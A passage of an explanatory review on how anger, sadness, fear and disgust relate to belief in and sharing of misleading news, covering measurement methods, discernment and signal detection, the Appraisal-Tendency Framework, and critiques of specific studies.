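# How anger, sadness and other specific emotions affect belief in and sharing of misleading news

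## What researchers measure when they study emotion, belief and sharing

Misleading news is false or deceptive content that someone presents as news. "Fake news", in the strict sense, means only invented stories that imitate news reports. Many writers also classify false content by intent. In *Sociology of emotion and affect*, Bellocchi, Graham and colleagues (2025) call it disinformation when people spread it on purpose and misinformation when they spread it unknowingly. Readers can seldom tell which of the two they are seeing, and other researchers use "misinformation" for both.

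Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, counted more than 4,000 scientific articles on false news since the 2016 US presidential election. Much of this work concerns reasoning, and psychologists who study emotion disagree about how emotion affects belief and sharing. Some think each emotion affects thinking differently, with anger speeding judgment and sadness slowing it. Others blame reliance on any emotion, or think that anger works through party loyalty, that it often shows a reader has recognized a story as false, or that it changes what people share more than what they believe. Their studies measure different feelings at different moments and relate them to different outcomes, so some of the results only seem to conflict.

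### Kinds of feeling and kinds of thinking

Psychologists describe feelings in two ways. On the dimensional view, a feeling has a valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and an arousal level (how activated the person is). Anger and fear are similar on this view because both are unpleasant and activating, while sadness is unpleasant but usually less activating. On the discrete view, anger, fear, sadness and disgust are separate states with separate causes and consequences, partly because each goes with its own appraisal, a judgment of how certain a situation is and who is responsible for it. A familiar label can cover more than one of these emotions. Dolan (2026) points out in *feeling angry makes people more likely to share news* that moral outrage contains both anger and disgust.

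*The Impact of Affect on the Perception of Fake News*, a systematic review from 2023, searched two databases and found 1,010 articles. After screening and a citation search, it included 31 studies. Twenty-three treated emotions as discrete and nine used dimensions, including two that did both. One study, which tracked heart rate and eye movements, did neither. The choice matters for research on anger and sadness because, if the two have opposite effects on belief, a study that combines them into a single "negative feeling" score may find no effect.

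Researchers also distinguish two kinds of thinking. Heuristic processing means judging by quick cues, such as the source or a stereotype, without examining the content. Deliberation is slow, effortful thinking that can check or override a first impression. In *Do Heuristic Cues Affect Misinformation Sharing?*, Sun and Xie (2026) pooled 31 studies of such cues, including other people's endorsements, fact-checking labels and agreement with what the reader already believes. They also counted anxiety as a cue, and of the five cues they examined, it had the strongest correlation with sharing (0.343, or about 12 per cent of the variation in sharing). Their meta-analysis is the most recent to include an emotion, but it has no pooled figure for anger or sadness.

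Researchers cannot observe deliberation directly, so they often use the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The score indicates how inclined a person is to think twice in general, but it is weak evidence of whether they did so about a particular headline. Response time is a more direct measure. *Fuel for Fake News*, a 2025 dissertation on anger, fear and joy, treats the time people need to reach a judgment as an outcome separate from their accuracy and their confidence. However, a slow answer may come from distraction rather than careful thought.

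### Three places an emotion can sit

Suppose Dana gets a parking fine in the morning and is still cross at lunch, when she opens her phone. This is her prior mood, which is unrelated to the news. She then reads a post claiming that the mayor has fitted gold taps in his private bathroom at public expense. The anger she feels at this claim is an emotional response. The post ends with "These THIEVES are laughing at us!!!", and the anger in that wording is expressed emotion. It may make Dana angrier, or she may take the capital letters as a sign that the writer is unreliable.

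Any of these can occur without the others. A dry, two-line report about the taps could enrage a reader who had been in a good mood. Dana's anger at the story is also more ambiguous than anger about the parking fine, because she may be angry at the mayor, which suggests that she believes the story, or at whoever made it up.

Lühring, Shetty and colleagues (2024), in *Emotions in misinformation studies*, criticize earlier work for not separating a person's prior emotional state from their response to a news item. Of the 31 studies in *The Impact of Affect on the Perception of Fake News*, 14 examined emotional features of the messages and 17 examined people's own feelings, more often after exposure to the false content than before it.

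### Producing and recording emotions

To create a mood before people see any headlines, experimenters can randomly assign them to write for a few minutes about either an event that made them angry or something dull, such as an ordinary day. If the angry group then believes more false headlines, and the gap is too large to be chance, the writing task caused it. This is the best evidence of cause that any method in this section provides. But the task's effect may not be the effect of anger alone. Remembering an argument with a relative may also bring back sadness, or partisan feeling if the argument was about politics, and the mood may have faded by the tenth headline. Careful experimenters therefore have people rate several emotions after writing. The result applies to anger people already feel when they see a headline, which may work differently from anger the headline provokes.

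Some experimenters tell participants to rely on their feelings or suppress them, rather than trying to change their mood. These instructions change what people do with an emotion but do not determine which emotion they have.

*The Impact of Affect on the Perception of Fake News* describes research on emotion and fake news as "almost entirely correlational", with one experiment on reliance on emotion as the clear exception. This seems a little harsh, since the paper's appendix includes comparisons between angry or anxious participants and a neutral group. But the label "experiment" can also make the evidence about emotion seem more causal than it is. Twenty-one of the 31 studies are labelled experiments, and in many of them the researchers controlled only the headlines, not the participants' feelings.

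The best-known questionnaire for recording mood is the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, or PANAS. Participants rate how strongly they feel each of 20 adjectives, such as "proud", "nervous" and "hostile", and the researcher combines the answers into a positive and a negative score. Neither "angry" nor "sad" is among the 20, so Lühring and colleagues had to add both, along with "surprised", "happy", "relaxed" and "stressed", for their survey of 422 people in Austria. Several of the original words ("interested", "alert", "attentive") describe concentration more than emotion, so a reader may get a high positive score simply by paying attention. The period that participants are asked about also matters. The Austrian participants reported their feelings over the past few days, whereas participants in the American study that the survey followed reported how they felt "at this moment".

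When participants report their mood before seeing the headlines, the headlines cannot have caused that mood. However, a third factor could still affect both mood and belief. For example, lack of sleep might worsen people's mood and also make them read carelessly, so bad mood and belief in misleading headlines could be correlated even if mood had no effect on belief.

Asking people to rate their emotions after each headline comes closer to capturing a reaction like Dana's to the taps. In the Austrian survey, participants saw 12 true and 12 false items about COVID-19 in random order. For each one, they wrote down their first thought, judged its accuracy, and then rated how angry, anxious, sad or happy it had made them. Because Lühring and colleagues chose the items and showed all of them to everybody, they can conclude that certain items caused more anger than others, but not that anger caused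 belief or disbelief. A reader who believes in the gold taps has a reason to be angry that a doubter lacks, so belief could be causing the anger. Changing the order of the questions does not solve this, because judging accuracy first may dampen the feelings people report afterwards, and naming a feeling first can weaken it and so alter the accuracy judgment.

Researchers can use sensors to measure emotion without asking participants to name what they feel. PsyPost's *negative emotions are linked to higher trust in political statements* describes a study in which researchers measured participants' sweat and heart rate as they read, and used software to estimate seven emotions from video of their faces. Sweat shows little besides arousal, so it may not distinguish an angry reader from a frightened one. The software can in principle tell them apart, if faces show what people feel.

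On social media, researchers mostly work with text and clicks. They count emotional words, train a program to recognise angry posts, or add up presses of Facebook's "Angry" button. *The temporal nature of emotions and misinformation*, a 2026 conference presentation, covers about 138 million tweets from about 29,000 Austrian users. One of the limitations it lists is that the program detects the emotion people expressed, not what they felt. Clicks on "Angry" are also ambiguous, since the anger may be aimed at the subject of the post or at its author. The many people who read without reacting don't appear in the data.

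Totals also don't show whether angry users posted the unreliable links. If angry tweets and links to unreliable sites both rise on the same day, a scandal could have prompted both, among different people. To connect the two, researchers have to follow individuals over time, as the Austrian analysis also does. Even then, something else may have caused both a person's anger that week and their sharing of an unreliable link.

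### Believing, discerning and sharing

Kwek, Peh and colleagues (2023), in *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, distinguish three meanings of "falling for" fake news: believing it, being unable to tell it from real news, and passing it on. Any of these can change without the others changing. The figures below are invented and describe one reader who sees 10 true and 10 false headlines when calm and a comparable set when angry.

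| Invented example | Calm | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines believed (of 10) | 7 | 8 |
| False headlines believed (of 10) | 3 | 5 |
| All headlines believed (of 20) | 10 | 13 |
| Discernment in belief | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 |
| True headlines shared (of 10) | 2 | 4 |
| False headlines shared (of 10) | 1 | 3 |
| Discernment in sharing | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |

Discernment is the share of true items a person believes minus the share of false items they believe. With rating scales, researchers subtract the average rating of false items from that of true items, as Pfänder and Altay did in their meta-analysis of 67 articles and 194,438 participants. In the example, anger raises overall belief but lowers discernment. A researcher could therefore conclude that anger makes people gullible if the study showed only false headlines, or better informed if it showed only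 true ones. Discernment in sharing does not change, but the angry reader shares three times as many false headlines with friends.

### The ceiling problem

Discernment can fall without a loss of skill. Suppose anger makes our reader more willing to believe any headline, enough to add two of each kind. The number of false headlines believed rises from 3 to 5. The number of true ones would rise from 7 to 9, but if two of them sound so odd that this reader would never believe them, it stops at 8. The result is 8 true and 5 false, the same as in the table. Discernment falls because belief in the true headlines reaches its limit while belief in the false ones can still rise.

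Even without a hard ceiling, subtraction can mislead. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate skill from readiness to believe. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, use it to distinguish truth sensitivity, the ability to tell true from false, from the acceptance threshold, the amount of plausibility a person requires before believing anything. In the simplest version, true and false headlines form two overlapping bell curves of plausibility, and the reader believes whatever lies above the threshold. The distance between the curves, written d′, measures sensitivity:

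d′ = z(share of true items believed) − z(share of false items believed)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For the calm reader, d′ is z(0.7) − z(0.3), or 0.52 + 0.52, which is about 1.05. If anger lowers the threshold without changing d′, and belief in false headlines rises to 0.5 (z = 0), then belief in true headlines must have a z of 1.05, which corresponds to a proportion of 0.85. Discernment, measured as the difference between the two proportions, is then 0.35. Half of the drop from 0.4 to 0.3 would therefore appear without any loss of ability, and ten true headlines are too few to distinguish a score of 8 from 8.5.

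With rating scales, the difference between the mean ratings of true and false items also depends on how people use the scale. In *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) kept the curves for true and false items one standard deviation apart and changed only how hypothetical readers used a seven-point scale. The difference was 0.997 when readers spread their ratings over the whole scale, 1.184 when they gave fewer high ratings, and 2.180 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s. An angry person who answers in extremes could therefore seem more discerning than a calm person who is equally able to tell true from false. Higham and colleagues recommend the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve instead, which is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one.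 It varied by only 0.019 across the same three cases.

Pfänder and Altay found that people are on average better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, so ratings of true items usually have some room to rise. In the Austrian survey, the average accuracy rating was 67 out of 100 for true items and 23 for false ones, which put false items closer to the bottom of the scale than true items were to the top. An emotion that made people doubt everything could also have lowered discernment in that survey, because ratings of true items had further to fall.

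A reader can also set a lower threshold for concordant news, which favours her political side, than for discordant news, which goes against it. Hubeny and colleagues call this myside bias. An emotion might widen the gap between the two thresholds without changing their average.

### Measuring sharing

People who have just judged whether a headline is true tend to answer differently when they are then asked whether they would share it. The two experiments with high-school students in *Good news or bad news?* therefore included no truth judgments. This avoided influencing the students' answers about sharing, but left unknown what they believed. Researchers can measure both belief and sharing by putting the two questions to separate groups, but they then can't tell whether a particular person shared a story that she thought was false.

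Most experiments record only what people say they would share. Data from real platforms show what people did share, but researchers using these data usually measure falsehood more crudely. *The temporal nature of emotions and misinformation* classifies a link as untrustworthy if its website scores below 60 with NewsGuard, which rates news sites. This method wrongly classifies accurate articles on low-rated sites as untrustworthy and misses false claims in memes and screenshots.

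## The view that each emotion brings its own way of thinking

The idea that anger and sadness affect belief differently comes largely from the Appraisal-Tendency Framework (ATF), which is older than the current research on fake news. Lerner and Keltner (2000) proposed it in *Beyond valence* as an alternative to theories that only compared good moods with bad ones. They focused mainly on what they called incidental emotions, such as Dana's anger about her parking fine when she reads about the mayor's gold taps.

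### From a parking fine to a headline

Suppose Dana thinks the warden singled her out, she knows exactly what happened, and somebody could still put it right. People who see an unpleasant event this way tend to become angry. The anger then inclines them to see later events the same way, even unrelated ones. Lerner and Keltner call this inclination an appraisal tendency. When Dana reads about the taps at lunch, she is quicker to blame the mayor, and surer she is right, than she would be on another day. If a storm had wrecked her car instead, she might have been sad, and sadness would have inclined her to look for causes in the circumstances. She might then have wondered whether the plumber had sent the wrong invoice.

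An emotion can start without an appraisal. Lerner and Tiedens (2006), in *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker*, describe experiments by Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards in which some participants moved their faces into angry or sad expressions without realizing it. The expressions alone affected how they explained events afterwards. Blaming someone more also makes people angrier, which leads them to blame more.

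Lerner and Keltner took their list of appraisals from Smith and Ellsworth (1985), who asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate the events behind them. Six ratings best distinguished the emotions: certainty, pleasantness, control, responsibility, attention and expected effort. The table shows three of these, along with each emotion's core theme, which summarizes the harm a person perceives. *Feelings and Consumer Decision Making* (Han, Lerner and Keltner, 2006) uses these themes alongside the ratings.

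| Emotion | Certainty | What controls the event | Who or what is responsible | Core theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | High | A person | Someone else | An offence against oneself or someone close |
| Fear | Low | The situation | Unclear | An uncertain threat |
| Sadness | Usually low | The situation | Circumstances | A loss that nobody can undo |
| Disgust | Usually high | Not a defining feature | Not a defining feature | Being too close to something repellent |

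The entry for sadness and certainty is the least secure. Han and colleagues class sadness as a low-certainty emotion, but someone whose friend has died may be very sad and have no doubt about what happened. Lerner and Tiedens allow for such cases, and expect a person who feels a mixture of anger and sadness, with high certainty, to respond like an angry person wherever certainty matters. Researchers testing the framework therefore need to measure how certain people feel as well as whether they are sad.

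### What people conclude and how deeply they think

Under the framework, an emotion can change the content of a judgment, such as whom a person blames or how likely an event seems. It can also change how deeply the person thinks in reaching that judgment. The 2000 version dealt only with content, and Lerner and Tiedens added depth in 2006.

In the experiments by Keltner, Ellsworth and Edwards, sad and angry participants read about the same ambiguous event. Sad participants attributed it more to the situation, while angry participants tended to blame a person. Emotions also make events that match them seem more likely. *Beyond Valence in the Perception of Likelihood* (DeSteno, Petty and colleagues, 2000) found that this bias depended on the specific emotion as well as on its valence. For example, Lerner and Tiedens report that angry people in that work thought it more likely than sad people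 did that a car dealer would knowingly sell someone a bad car, but they did not overestimate the likelihood of sad events, such as a best friend moving away.

DeSteno and other colleagues later tested this idea with persuasive messages asking people to support a higher city sales tax. Some participants read that traffic delays would get worse without the tax, and others read that infants with special needs would suffer. Angry participants found the traffic argument more convincing, and sad participants the one about infants. This experiment is closer to news than most of the early ones, because participants responded to claims about what would happen. But it doesn't show whether one group thought harder than the other.

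The prediction about how deeply people think is based on how certain each emotion makes them feel. People who feel sure that they understand a situation have little reason to examine it further, so they judge by whatever cue is at hand, while people who feel unsure keep looking. On this account, anger should lead to heuristic processing and fear to deliberation, although both are unpleasant. Happiness, another high-certainty emotion, should have the same effect as anger.

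### Fear, anger and estimates of risk

Lerner and Keltner first tested the framework on the content of judgments. In questionnaires, 97 students reported how prone they were to fear and anger. The students then estimated how many Americans die each year from 12 causes, such as strokes and floods, knowing that car accidents killed 50,000. A theory based on valence predicts that both fearful and angry students will give high, pessimistic estimates. The ATF predicts high estimates from fearful students, who see events as unpredictable, and low ones from angry students, who feel certain and in control.

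The results narrowly favoured the ATF. In an analysis that included both traits, fear predicted higher estimates (t = 2.39) and anger predicted lower ones (t = −2.00, just past the usual threshold for statistical significance). Students prone to anger were often prone to fear as well (r = 0.48), so the analysis adjusted each trait for the other. The published figures imply that, without this adjustment, students prone to anger gave estimates much like everyone else's (a correlation of about −0.10, too weak to rule out chance in a sample of this size). The study also measured lasting traits rather than changing anyone's mood, so it could not establish cause.

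In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner added studies in which they induced the emotions. Participants estimated their own chances, compared with their peers', of events such as having a heart attack at 50 or marrying someone wealthy. Fearful people were pessimistic and angry people optimistic, with the angry people's estimates closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. When choosing how to respond to an imaginary disease outbreak, fearful people preferred the safe option and angry people the risky one.

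The explanation for these results is less well established than the results. Lerner and Tiedens write that emotion affected risk estimates through both certainty and control. According to the abstract of the 2001 paper, it did so only through control, though both appraisals influenced how strong the effects were. The difference matters for research on news because the prediction that angry people think less is based on certainty.

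After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and other colleagues found the same contrast in a national sample of Americans. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that people who were mainly angry thought further attacks less likely than frightened people did, and supported tougher policies. The researchers also induced fear or anger about the attacks experimentally, which changed how people rated even unrelated risks, such as catching the flu.

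Lerner and Tiedens think this optimism is only about one's own outcomes, so angry people can also expect more traffic jams. Anger's effect on risk-taking also depends on the source of the risk. In *Emotion, Decision, and Risk*, Kugler, Connolly and Ordóñez (2012) had participants write about something that made them afraid or angry and then make choices for real money. The angry participants took more risks than the fearful ones in lotteries, as the framework predicts, but fewer when the risk came from what another person might do. This may be because anger makes people less trusting, as other research that Lerner and Tiedens review has found. Believing a headline usually requires trusting somebody, so a lottery may be a poor guide to how anger affects belief in news.

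*Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017), which combines new experiments with a meta-analysis, found that anger's effect on risk taking was stronger in men than in women. An average across both may therefore describe neither group well. Lerner and Keltner's first study, however, had found no such difference in risk estimates.

### Stereotypes, experts and arguments

*Negative affect and social perception* (Bodenhausen, Sheppard and Kramer, 1994) describes three of the founding experiments on depth of thought, which compared anger with sadness. In the first, angry participants relied more on stereotypes than sad ones did when judging other people. In the other two, participants read arguments for unpopular positions, and the credibility of the person making the argument influenced angry participants' agreement more than sad participants'.

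This work is good evidence that anger makes people think less, but not that sadness makes them think more, though writers on misinformation often cite it for both claims. In the stereotyping experiment, sad participants did not differ from participants in a neutral mood, so the experiment gives no reason to expect sadness to make people judge more carefully. The difference between angry and sad participants came from the effect of anger.

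Tiedens and Linton (2001) proposed certainty as the explanation and tested it more directly. Participants wrote about past events that had made them either angry or worried. Then, in what appeared to be a separate study, they completed an opinion survey that measured how far they relied on a source's expertise. Han and colleagues report that angry participants relied on it more than worried ones, and that feelings of certainty helped to account for the difference. Because anger and worry also differ in other ways, such as how much control people feel they have, Tiedens and Linton also varied certainty independently of emotion. Lerner and Tiedens report that certainty still affected whether people processed information heuristically or systematically. This is better evidence for the role of certainty than any comparison of two emotions, because it rules out the other differences between them.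 It also implies that sad people who feel certain should take shortcuts, and that angry people who have doubts should look more closely.

In an experiment by Small and Lerner on welfare policy, sad participants recommended more support for welfare recipients than angry ones did. This difference disappeared among participants who had to do a second task while making their recommendations. The second task led sad participants to recommend less support, as angry participants did, but didn't change angry participants' recommendations. This suggests that the sad participants had been doing extra thinking that the second task prevented, and that the angry participants had been doing little of it. However, welfare support has no correct level, so the experiment can't show whether the extra thinking improved anyone's judgment.

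Extra thinking sometimes makes judgment worse. In *Sadness and susceptibility to judgmental bias*, Bodenhausen, Gabriel and Lineberger (2000) found that sad participants were more susceptible than people in a neutral mood to anchoring, in which an arbitrary number pulls people's later estimates towards it. For example, someone who is first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres will probably guess a higher figure than someone who is asked about 500. One explanation is that considering the number brings to mind facts that fit it, and thinking harder brings up more of them. A detailed false story might have a similar effect if readers who dwell on it think of more reasons why it could be true.

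Uncertainty does not always lead to more thought either. *Emotional Certainty and Health Communications*, a dissertation, found that uncertain emotions impeded people's processing of messages about highly relevant health threats. People at risk tend to avoid information that would disturb their sense of security, and the author proposes that emotions high in certainty give them the confidence to face it. A frightened reader may therefore scroll past a worrying story instead of checking it.

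### When the effect should stop

Under this framework, the carry-over should weaken as the emotion fades. It should also appear only in judgments related to the emotion's appraisals, a rule Han and colleagues call the matching constraint. For example, fear should affect judgments of risk but not of fairness, because fairness has little to do with certainty or control. Judging whether a headline is true does involve certainty, so judgments of news seem to meet this condition.

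A third limit is that an emotion should stop affecting other judgments once its goal has been met, even if the person still feels it. Goldberg, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) made participants angry about a crime and then had them judge unrelated, fictional cases. Angry participants were more punitive when the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality, but not when they learned that he had been punished. In follow-up interviews, participants firmly believed that whether he was punished had not influenced them. If this result applies to news, a letter cancelling Dana's fine could change how she judges the story about the mayor, even if she is still angry.

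People who watch their own reasoning should also be less affected by their emotions. In another experiment by Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock, anger no longer predicted how harshly participants punished defendants when the participants expected to be accountable for their judgments. Accountability can also limit the effect of happiness. In Bodenhausen's *Happiness and stereotypic thinking in social judgment* (1994), happy people relied more on stereotypes unless they had been told they would be held accountable, so they were apparently able to think carefully but needed a reason to do so.

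A warning may not stop an emotion from affecting people's choices. Han and Lerner gave participants one object and let them exchange it for another. People usually keep what they have, but disgusted participants swapped more often than neutral ones, even when the objects were two plain boxes of the same size and weight. In related work, disgust led people to get rid of their possessions even after researchers had warned them not to. Han and colleagues conclude that people may rarely correct for an emotion, because they seldom monitor their own judgment and find it difficult when they try.

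### The rival view that bad moods make people sceptical

Other psychologists think valence matters more than certainty. Their view has two versions, with different implications for news. In the first, people in a bad mood expect bad things. Johnson and Tversky (1983) gave participants newspaper stories that put them in a good or a bad mood, then asked how many people die each year from various causes. Those in a bad mood gave higher figures. A bad mood might therefore make any grim headline seem more plausible, whether true or false.

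In the second version, mood affects how people think. A bad mood indicates that something is wrong and so encourages caution, while a good mood indicates that all is well. The social psychologist Joseph Forgas has applied this idea to gullibility. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* (Martel, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) summarizes research showing that negative moods generally make people more sceptical, whereas positive moods make them more gullible and worse at detecting deception. Koch and Forgas (2012) also found that sadness reduces the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly. Familiar claims may seem true partly because they evoke a positive feeling, which sadness could weaken.

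More sceptical people may simply need more convincing before they believe any headline, which would lower their belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Detecting deception requires truth sensitivity, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones. Studies that test this account on news therefore need to include both kinds.

There is also a problem with applying this account to anger. Lerner and Tiedens point out that researchers who studied "negative" mood and careful thinking typically made people sad. Those studies show at most that sadness makes people more careful, which the ATF also predicts. The two accounts make different predictions about anger. If any bad mood makes people sceptical, Dana's parking fine should protect her a little against the story of the gold taps, whereas the ATF predicts that it will make her less careful.

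### Which comparisons can settle the disagreement

Any difference between the effects of anger and sadness could be due to arousal, because anger is more activating. Sorting emotions by valence, arousal or certainty leads to different predictions about how carefully people will think.

| Moods compared | If only valence matters | If only arousal matters | If certainty matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger and sadness | No difference | Difference | Less thought in anger |
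| Anger and fear | No difference | No difference | Less thought in anger |
| Sadness and fear | No difference | Difference | No difference |
| Anger and excited happiness | Difference | No difference | No difference |

Studies in this debate most often compare anger with sadness, but that comparison cannot separate the effects of certainty and arousal. Comparing anger with fear is more informative because the two are alike in valence and arousal. Tiedens and Linton's comparison of anger with worry therefore supports the ATF more strongly than Bodenhausen's comparison of anger with sadness. In his work on happiness, Bodenhausen also found that excitement and energetic arousal did not explain why happy people relied more on stereotypes. That counts against arousal as a general explanation, but it doesn't show what explains the effect of anger.

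The last prediction in the table assumes that happy people feel certain about what is happening. The certainty account predicts no difference between sadness and fear only if sad people are as uncertain as frightened people, and they may not be.

An emotion's core theme can also lead to a different prediction than its appraisals. Raghunathan and Pham (1999) offered anxious and sad participants a choice between a safe job with a low reward and a risky job with a high reward. Anxious participants preferred the safe job, and sad participants preferred the risky one. Han and colleagues argue that anxious people want to reduce uncertainty, whereas sad people have suffered a loss and look for rewards. The theme of loss predicts the sad participants' choice better than the appraisals do. If sadness makes people see events as uncertain and beyond anyone's control, it should make them cautious, as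 fear does. Having two ways to derive a prediction makes the framework harder to refute, unless researchers say beforehand which one they will use.

### What the framework predicts about misleading news

The ATF predicts that angry readers will give more weight to cues and less to content, not that they will believe more news of every kind. Suppose a false report appears on a site that copies a national broadcaster's logo, while a true report appears on a small site that Dana has never heard of. If she relies on the source, she will believe the false report and reject the true one. But if the false report comes from a site she already knows to be unreliable, the same shortcut will lead her to reject it. Anger should therefore lower discernment when cues are misleading, and have little effect, or even help, when they are good.

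The content of the story matters as well. An angry reader should be more likely to believe that a minister caused a food shortage on purpose, and a sad reader should be more likely to believe that a drought caused it. False stories often name a culprit, so anger could make many of them more persuasive. But if angry people think they will be fine, they should be less inclined than frightened people to believe a false report that a new disease is about to reach them. An experiment could therefore find that anger raises or lowers belief, depending on whether its headlines mostly blame someone or warn of danger.

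The framework predicts that sad readers will read more carefully, and so be better at telling true news from false, if they feel uncertain and know enough to find the errors. It also predicts that they will be more likely to believe sad stories, which makes them worse at spotting false ones that are sad. Disgust usually comes with a feeling of certainty, so the framework suggests that disgusted readers will judge quickly. They may also avoid a story altogether, without deciding whether it is true, because disgust makes people want to push repellent things away.

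Misinformation researchers have usually tested a simpler version of this view. In *How individuals cope with anger- and sadness-induced narrative misinformation on social media*, Zhao, Shaw and Ma (2024) predict that anger makes false stories seem truer and reduces people's intention to correct them, while sadness does the reverse. This prediction needs the extra assumption that people who think less about a false story will usually believe it. They also apply the framework to anger that the story itself provokes, whereas in most of the founding experiments, researchers created a mood first and then asked participants about something unrelated. Researchers who test the view with news therefore have to check that assumption and, when the story provokes the anger, rule out the possibility that people became angry because they already believed it.

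Lerner and Tiedens mention another exception that could matter for political news. Angry people want to see injustice put right, and if they think closer examination would help, they may think harder than sad people do. Dana, for example, might spend her evening searching the council's published accounts for the taps.

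## How felt and expressed anger and sadness affect belief in news

Few researchers have compared anger with sadness using misleading news. Zhao and colleagues came closest to doing this for the emotions a story provokes, and *The Effect of the Expressed Anger and Sadness on Online News Believability* (Deng and Chau, 2021) compared the two emotions as expressed in a story's wording. Most other evidence covers only one of the two emotions or concerns something other than news.

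### An angry story and a sad one

Zhao and colleagues showed 401 people one false Facebook post each. For 200 people, the post claimed that a climate bill would raise grocery prices. For the other 201, it claimed that dollar bills covered with fentanyl, a powerful opioid, were causing accidental overdoses. Within each topic, the researchers randomly assigned people to read either a plain version of the claim or one told as a personal story, by an angry shopper in the climate post and a sad mother in the fentanyl post. Participants then rated how angry and sad they felt, how true the post seemed, and how likely they were to correct it, for example by advising the person who posted it to check its authenticity.

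The table compares the predictions with the results. Each one-point increase in anger or sadness was associated with a change of roughly b points in the outcome, which was measured on a seven-point scale.

| Relationship | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anger and perceived truth | Anger raises it | No clear effect |
| Anger and intention to correct | Anger lowers it | Anger raised it (b = 0.22) |
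| Anger and perceived risk | Anger lowers it | No clear effect |
| Sadness and perceived truth | Sadness lowers it | Sadness raised it (b = 0.24) |
| Sadness and intention to correct | Sadness raises it | Sadness raised it (b = 0.35) |
| Sadness and perceived risk | Sadness raises it | Sadness raised it (b = 0.19) |

Only one of the four predictions about truth and correction was supported. Zhao and colleagues describe their hypothesis about anger as partly supported, but its one significant result was in the opposite direction to the prediction. They also write in the abstract that sadness "decreases susceptibility to narrative misinformation's negative effects", which is hard to reconcile with the finding that sadder readers thought the false post was truer. They write that sadness improves people's ability to discern falsehoods, but both posts were false, so the experiment could not measure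 how well readers told true from false.

Even the difference in correction between sadness and anger is smaller than it looks. Sadness made the fentanyl post more believable, and people who believed it more were less inclined to correct it. The published figures imply that this offset about 0.15 of sadness's direct effect of 0.35 on correction, leaving a total effect of about 0.20, almost the same as the figure for anger.

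Sadness raised both belief and the intention to correct, possibly because the questions about correction were mostly about checking. A reader who is upset by a story and half believes it may well want somebody to check it.

These figures don't show that an emotion caused anything, because the researchers randomly assigned the version of the post, not the feeling, and belief could have caused the feeling. For the climate post, people who said the issue matched their own views were less angry and believed the post more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the angry readers probably thought the story contradicted what they already believed. If so, their anger was partly a sign of disbelief.

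The random assignment does support the conclusion that telling the claim as an emotional story had little effect on belief. Across both topics, the correlation between seeing the story version and perceived truth was −0.04.

The comparison between anger and sadness has two further problems. The first is that each emotion had its own topic. Zhao and colleagues tried to avoid this in a pilot study with 60 people by writing different stories about the same issue. For example, a single mother struggling under the climate policy was meant to make readers sad, and the angry shopper was meant to make them angry. Each story produced high levels of both emotions, so the researchers went back to using one topic per emotion. As they acknowledge, the topic may explain the results. Many readers have already made up their minds about a climate bill because it is a partisan matter, while few will have a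 settled view about fentanyl on banknotes.

The other problem is that the sad story hardly made people sadder. Average sadness was 4.76 after the story and 4.36 after the plain version, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). The story about grocery prices had a much clearer effect on anger, which averaged 4.70 compared with 3.56. The sad story raised sadness only through readers' absorption in it, which psychologists call transportation. The sad readers may therefore have believed the post because they were absorbed in it, rather than because they were sad.

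Angrier readers of the climate post were less willing to take action on the issue (b = −0.23). Zhao and colleagues present this result as support for the appraisal account, since it might mean that anger made readers feel safe and in control. But there is a simpler explanation. One of the actions was asking officials to address climate change, and a reader furious about what a climate bill does to food prices would probably refuse to do that, however safe he felt.

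In the face-tracking study that PsyPost described, slight facial expressions of anger or sadness were also associated with higher trust in political statements. The participants were mostly university students, and here too the trust may have come before the expressions.

### Anger and COVID-19 rumours

Zhao and colleagues based their prediction about anger and perceived truth partly on *Anger contributes to the spread of COVID-19 misinformation* (Han, Cha and Lee, 2020), a survey of 513 South Korean adults in April 2020, shortly before a general election. Participants rated how far they agreed with "I am angry" and "I am afraid" when thinking about the outbreak. They then read 12 false claims, such as that garlic prevents infection or that hair dryers kill the virus, and said whether each was scientifically credible. On average, they judged about three credible.

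The paper's main finding is that angry people believed more of these claims and frightened people did not. Such a difference between anger and fear would be good evidence for the appraisal account. But in Han, Cha and Lee's supplemental appendix (2020), the simple correlation with belief is about the same for anger (0.10) as for fear (0.11), and each emotion on its own accounts for only about one per cent of the variation in belief.

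Anger looks more important in the regression, where its coefficient is 0.58. That figure is easy to misread, because the analysis allowed the effect of anger to depend on political ideology, which participants rated from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely liberal). The estimated number of extra false claims that went with one more point of anger was:

0.58 − 0.12 × ideology

The coefficient of 0.58 therefore describes someone with an ideology of zero, which isn't on the scale. The estimate is 0.46 extra claims believed out of 12 for an extreme conservative, 0.10 for a moderate and −0.26 for an extreme liberal, for whom anger went with slightly less belief. The difference by ideology was only just significant (p = 0.036). The survey is thus some evidence that angry conservatives were more credulous, and weak evidence that angry people in general were.

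Han, Cha and Lee had planned to measure anger by combining "I am angry" with "I am disgusted", but the two answers did not agree well enough, so they used a single question, according to a note in *Anger contributes to the spread of COVID-19 misinformation*. The survey had no question about sadness. It could not measure discernment because all 12 claims were false, and it could not establish cause because nobody manipulated anger.

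### False details about a film

Greenstein and Franklin (2020), in *Anger Increases Susceptibility to Misinformation*, provide stronger evidence that anger itself has an effect, because they randomly assigned which participants to make angry. But they use "misinformation" to mean a false detail suggested to a witness after an event, which is narrower than misleading news.

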